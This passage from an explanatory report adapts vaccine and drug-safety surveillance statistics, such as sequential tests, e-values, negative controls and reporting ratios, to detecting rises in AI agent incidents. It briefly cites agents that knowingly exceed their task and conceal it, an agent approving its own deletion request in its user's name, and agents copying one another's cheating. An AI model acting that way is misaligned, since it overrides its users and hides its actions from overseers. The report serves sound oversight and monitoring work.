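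Other monitors rely on what happened in each case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists only 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed, and 25 of the 44 involve both. The five warning levels in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* depend on which behaviours have appeared and whether they have occurred outside research. One well-documented case can therefore raise the level, while a hundred more posts about a known failure might not. Both methods can register a new kind of failure the first time it happens, though neither estimates a rate.

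The companies that run the agents could track incidents better than any of these monitors, because their logs should show whether an approval came from the user or the agent, and how many tasks the agents performed. The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

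## Drug and vaccine surveillance: other ways to set the background

Clinical trials are too small to reveal the rarest harms of a new medicine, so regulators keep watching for them after it goes on sale. They face much the same problem as someone counting AI incidents. Some vaccinated people would have strokes, seizures and blood clots even without the vaccine, doctors report only some of these events, and a vaccination campaign can reach millions of people within weeks. But health systems record how many doses they give, and medical statisticians have developed several ways to deal with an uncertain background rate.

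### Checking the count every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, receives new health records every week. If its analysts ran an ordinary test each time, false alarms would accumulate. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) describes the project's solution, the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which uses one threshold for the whole monitoring period.

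Let μ be the number of incidents expected so far from the background, and n the number counted. If something has multiplied the rate by R, the count is Poisson with mean Rμ. Dividing the probability of the count under this explanation by its probability under background alone gives the likelihood ratio

e^((1 − R)μ) × Rⁿ

The analyst doesn't know R, so the test uses the best-fitting value, n/μ. The logarithm of the ratio is then

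LLR = μ − n + n ln(n/μ)

when n is above μ, and zero otherwise. The analyst raises the alarm as soon as the LLR reaches a critical value, and stops without an alarm if μ reaches a limit chosen in advance. For a limit of 20 expected incidents, with no alarm allowed before the third incident, the critical value is 3.29. That keeps the chance of any false alarm during the whole period at 5%.

At two data losses a month, it takes ten months to reach 20 expected losses. If the rate had quadrupled when monitoring began, the alarm would come after about three weeks on average. If it had doubled, the test would detect the rise 94% of the time, after an average of 3.3 months. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on old records in which an earlier version of the method detected a type of bowel obstruction, a known side effect of a rotavirus vaccine,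 after 2,589 doses.

### When the history is short

MaxSPRT treats the background rate as exactly known. *A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance* (Li and Kulldorff, 2010) removed this assumption. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) advises using the conditional version when the historical group is less than five times the size of the group to be monitored. Anyone counting AI incidents would almost always need the conditional version.

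The conditional version uses the same likelihood ratio as the Li and Ma formula, so its LLR is Z²/2, where Z is the Li and Ma significance. The two methods use different thresholds, and in the conditional version τ falls as continued monitoring lengthens the on period.

Suppose the organisation has a baseline of 20 data losses over ten months and plans to watch until it has counted 20 more. The manual page *CV.CondPoisson*, for software that calculates these thresholds, happens to use those counts as its example. With no alarm allowed before the second loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm overall, the critical value is 3.149. That corresponds to a Z of 2.5, compared with 1.6 for a single test at the 5% level. Solving the Li and Ma formula for τ shows how quickly the losses must arrive to raise the alarm:

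| New losses since monitoring began | Alarm if they arrive within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days |
| 3 | 6 days |
| 4 | 12 days |
| 5 | 18 days |
| 6 | 24 days |
| 7 | 31 days |
| 8 | 38 days |

If eight losses came at even intervals over a month, the sixth would trigger the alarm on day 23. The organisation would not have to wait for the end of the month or correct for checking the count every day.

These tests assume that counted incidents won't later be removed or reclassified. Silva and Maro give an example in which analysts compare the four weeks after vaccination with the following eight, so each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first four weeks. If the first four cases all fall there, p is 0.012 and the analysts raise the alarm. If a later correction moves one of them to the comparison period, p becomes 0.11. Editors of incident databases make similar corrections when they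 merge duplicates. Silva and Maro suggest deciding in advance how many incidents might later be withdrawn and setting the threshold high enough to allow for them. Late additions to the new count are less of a problem, since they delay an alarm but don't create a false one.

### Monitoring with no end date

An organisation that runs AI agents may want to monitor them indefinitely. MaxSPRT does not allow this, but newer "anytime-valid" tests do. They use e-values, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) defines as non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if only background is present. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 in a fair or unfavourable game. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so an analyst can check the e-value at any time and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

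Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, built such tests for crash reports and customer complaints at Netflix. The rate may vary through the day or week. For a known expected count μ, and with their tuning parameter set to 1, the formula reduces to

E = n! × e^μ / (1 + μ)^(n + 1)

Eight losses against two expected give an E of 15, just short of the alarm threshold, and nine give 45, which passes it. MaxSPRT, with its limit of 20 expected incidents, would raise the alarm at seven, so the test that can run indefinitely needs two more incidents here. Grosso and colleagues note that these tests correct for repeated looks but not for searching many categories, so the trials factor across categories still applies.

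### Measuring the error in a historical baseline

None of these thresholds helps if the old rate is a poor guide to the new one. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers had this problem. An older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although clinical studies had found the opposite. The recorded seizure rate had been changing a lot over time, most likely because the health systems had become better at collecting data, which in this report's terms is a change in the reporting probability.

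Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured such errors in records of people vaccinated against swine flu in 2009 and 2010. They chose 93 "negative controls", conditions that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm about one of them is false. They compared each condition's rate in the 28 days after vaccination with its rate the year before, and tested the difference each month at the 5% level.

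| Correction | False alarms, previous year as baseline | False alarms, same people as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| MaxSPRT and negative controls | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Correcting for repeated looks at the data still left more than three times the intended number of false alarms. The researchers had already adjusted the historical rates for age and sex, and say they did not expect so much error to remain.

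To remove it, they used the negative controls to estimate the average error in the logarithm of the rate ratio, m, and its spread, σ. For a single test, the corrected significance is

Z = (ln R − m) / √(σ² + s²)

where R is the measured rate ratio and s is the chance error in its logarithm. With unlimited data s vanishes, and if m is zero, Z becomes the ceiling from the theory section, with σ in place of ln u. Negative controls therefore replace a guess about the uncertainty in τ with a measurement.

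An AI developer could do the same. Suppose an update changes only the agents' deletion tool, and incident types that the update could not affect, such as mistranslated documents, rise by a factor of 1.5 on average, with a typical scatter of a factor of 1.3. The fourfold rise in data losses then has a significance of only about two sigma. The method needs 50 to 100 negative controls with enough incidents in each, far more than the 18 or so types of action in the Observatory's data from X. It also assumes that press interest in data losses grew about as much as press interest in the controls.

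The last column of the table shows the results of a simpler remedy. Schuemie and colleagues compared each person's 28 days after vaccination with the rest of that person's season, which left hardly any systematic error. A developer whose update reaches customers on different dates could likewise compare each customer's weeks with the update to that customer's weeks without it.

### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

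In late February 2021, doctors began reporting unusual blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Pottegård and colleagues (*Arterial Events, Venous Thromboembolism, Thrombocytopenia, and Bleeding*, 2021) used the national health registers of Denmark and Norway to count hospital contacts within 28 days of a first dose among all 281,264 people aged 18 to 65 who received one between February 9 and March 11. They compared this count with the number expected from pre-pandemic rates in the general population, adjusted for age, sex and country.

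| Condition | Observed | Expected | Ratio (95% range) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots and other events in arteries | 83 | 86 | 0.97 (0.77–1.20) | – |
| Clots in veins | 59 | 30 | 1.97 (1.50–2.54) | 4.6 |
| Clots in the veins that drain the brain | 7 | 0.35 | 20.25 (8.14–41.73) | 5.2 |

SPS, a British medicines advice service, gives the ratio for brain clots, from which the expected count of 0.35 follows. The Z values treat the expected counts as exact. Seven cases in a narrow category were stronger evidence than 59 in a broad one, and they also depended less on the background. If the true expected number of vein clots had been 28% higher, the result would have fallen to three sigma. For brain clots, the background would have had to be more than four times as high. (The seven may include some of the cases that first raised suspicion, in which case they are not an independent test.)

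An error of 28% is quite possible. According to slides published by the Danish Health Authority, the vaccinated group consisted almost entirely of health and social workers. They may have been healthier than the general population, which would make the expected counts too high, or quicker to get symptoms checked, which would raise the observed counts. In Scotland, the choice of comparison changed the result. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* reports more vein clots than expected among vaccinated people aged 16 to 59. The excess disappeared when the researchers instead compared patients who had clots with similar people who had not. They trusted the second comparison more because it matched people more closely.

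Doctors identified the new cause from the patients' symptoms and blood tests. According to *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2*, the clots were in unusual places, such as the veins of the brain or abdomen, and the patients had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The probable cause is an immune reaction to the protein platelet factor 4. Doctors already knew that the blood thinner heparin could trigger such a reaction, but these patients had not taken it. The count in Denmark and Norway could not have revealed this, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health says the study did not examine the syndrome directly.

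For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a distinctive pattern in the logs, such as an agent approving its own deletion request in its user's name. Investigators who found that pattern in a few cases could search for it in old logs, much as doctors can test a patient for the antibody. An observed-to-expected analysis would also require the number of tasks performed and the earlier rate of that failure, and usually only the developer has these figures.

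### Comparing reports within one database

Many drug-safety databases consist of reports that doctors and patients choose to send in, with no record of how many people took each drug. Analysts therefore ask whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. *Characteristic analysis of adverse reactions of finerenone*, a study of a kidney drug, gives the usual measure, the reporting odds ratio. An invented example applies it to AI agents:

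| | Reports of data loss | Reports of other failures |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | 20 | 80 |
| All other agents | 50 | 950 |

reporting odds ratio = (20 × 950) / (80 × 50) = 4.75

The 95% range is 2.7 to 8.4. Analysts typically require at least three reports of the combination and a range entirely above 1, so this result would count as a signal.

The ratio needs no exposure figures. If the new agent becomes twice as popular, both numbers in its row double and the ratio stays the same. Some changes in reporting cancel in the same way:

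| What changed | New agent: data loss, other | Other agents: data loss, other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 80 | 50, 950 | 4.75 |
| People report every failure of the new agent twice as often | 40, 160 | 50, 950 | 4.75 |
| People report data losses by all agents twice as often | 40, 80 | 100, 950 | 4.75 |
| People report only the new agent's data losses twice as often | 40, 80 | 50, 950 | 9.5 |
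| Engineers fix half of the new agent's other failures | 20, 40 | 50, 950 | 9.5 |

The fourth change is what drug researchers call stimulated reporting or notoriety bias. A news story about the new agent deleting files would cause it, doubling the ratio with no increase in harm. If the rows were this month and last year instead of two groups of products, publicity about data losses in general would have the same effect. In the last row, the agent has become safer but looks worse, because data losses now make up a larger share of its failures.

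The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab can lead to PML, a rare and dangerous brain infection. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* concludes that intense coverage of PML has probably made doctors more likely to report it in patients taking the drug, an effect called stimulated reporting. Even a well-established side effect can therefore have an exaggerated reporting ratio. The researchers tried to check reporting ratios against true infection rates, but few such rates exist, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 100 published studies of reporting ratios, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused the harm.

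An analyst can at least calculate how strongly publicity would have to affect reporting to explain a result. In the example, the lower end of the range would reach 1 if people were 2.7 times as likely to report data losses, relative to other failures, for the new agent as for other agents. One viral post could plausibly have that effect. Applying the method to AI incidents would also require every report to name the product and use consistent categories.

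### Giving the new version to a random tenth of users

The surest way to know the background is to create a comparison group. Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first, which engineers call a canary test. Suppose a developer randomly assigns a tenth of its agents' traffic to a new model version. If the new version is no riskier, each incident has a one-in-ten chance of involving it, so τ is 9 by design. If six of the next 20 data losses involve the new version, the exact test gives p = 0.011, or 2.3 sigma.

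As in the earlier comparison between model versions, growth in use and general publicity cancel. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, prove this for rates that vary over time. Let λ(t) be the rate for all traffic on the old version. If a share ρ goes to the new version, which multiplies the risk by R, the two groups have rates ρRλ(t) and (1 − ρ)λ(t). The chance that the next incident comes from the new version is

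ρR / (ρR + 1 − ρ)

and λ(t) has cancelled. With ρ = 0.1 and R = 1, this is one in ten at all times.

In one of Lindon and Malek's examples, engineers at a streaming company counted successful video starts on the old and new versions of an app. The new version had a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The test detected it in less than a second, and the company stopped the release. Engineers want to watch such a test continuously, so Lindon and Malek use an e-value. Their simplest alternative hypothesis treats every split of the 20 incidents, from none on the new version to all 20, as equally likely in advance, so each has a probability of 1/21. If the versions are equally risky, the probability of exactly six on the new version is 0.0089. Dividing 1/21 by 0.0089 gives an e-value of 5.4, well below the alarm threshold of 20. Seven incidents on the new version would give 24 and raise the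 alarm.

Random assignment does not make incidents independent. If the 20 losses came in pairs with a shared cause, the evidence would be three causes out of ten, and p would be 0.07. Harm can also spread between the groups. An agent on the new version might corrupt a shared file that an agent on the old version then uses, or agents might copy one another's cheating, as in Vaid's experiments. The old version's count then rises too, and the comparison understates the difference. Assigning whole companies to one version would prevent most of this spread between groups, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare.

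The main obstacle is that serious incidents are rare. If all traffic produces two data losses a month, a tenth of it would produce one every five months. Even if the new version were four times as dangerous, the developer would typically need more than ten months to reach three sigma, and might have replaced the model by then. Giving the new version half the traffic would shorten this to under five months but cause about 14 extra losses instead of six.

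Vaccine trials have the same limitation. *Thromboembolic and hemorrhagic risks after vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* combined eight randomised trials with nearly 200,000 participants and found no significant increase in clots overall. SPS puts the excess of brain clots in Denmark and Norway at 2.5 per 100,000 vaccinations. At that rate, the trials would have produced only a few extra cases even if everyone in the vaccine groups had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. The registers covered more people who had received it, so they could be used to detect a harm that the trials were too small to show.

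An AI developer could get larger counts by including near misses, such as deletions that a safeguard blocked. If near misses were 20 times as common as actual losses, and the new version raised both by the same factor, the ten-month test would take about 16 days. The developer would also need a rule for ending a test that finds nothing. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) proposes stopping once the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, which requires far more than 20 incidents.

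Many staged releases are not random. A company may start with its own employees or its most enthusiastic customers, who give agents different tasks and report failures more readily, so τ is no longer 9. The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code reached different users on different dates. Comparing users who had each change with those who did not yet have it might have separated the three causes sooner, if the groups were otherwise similar.
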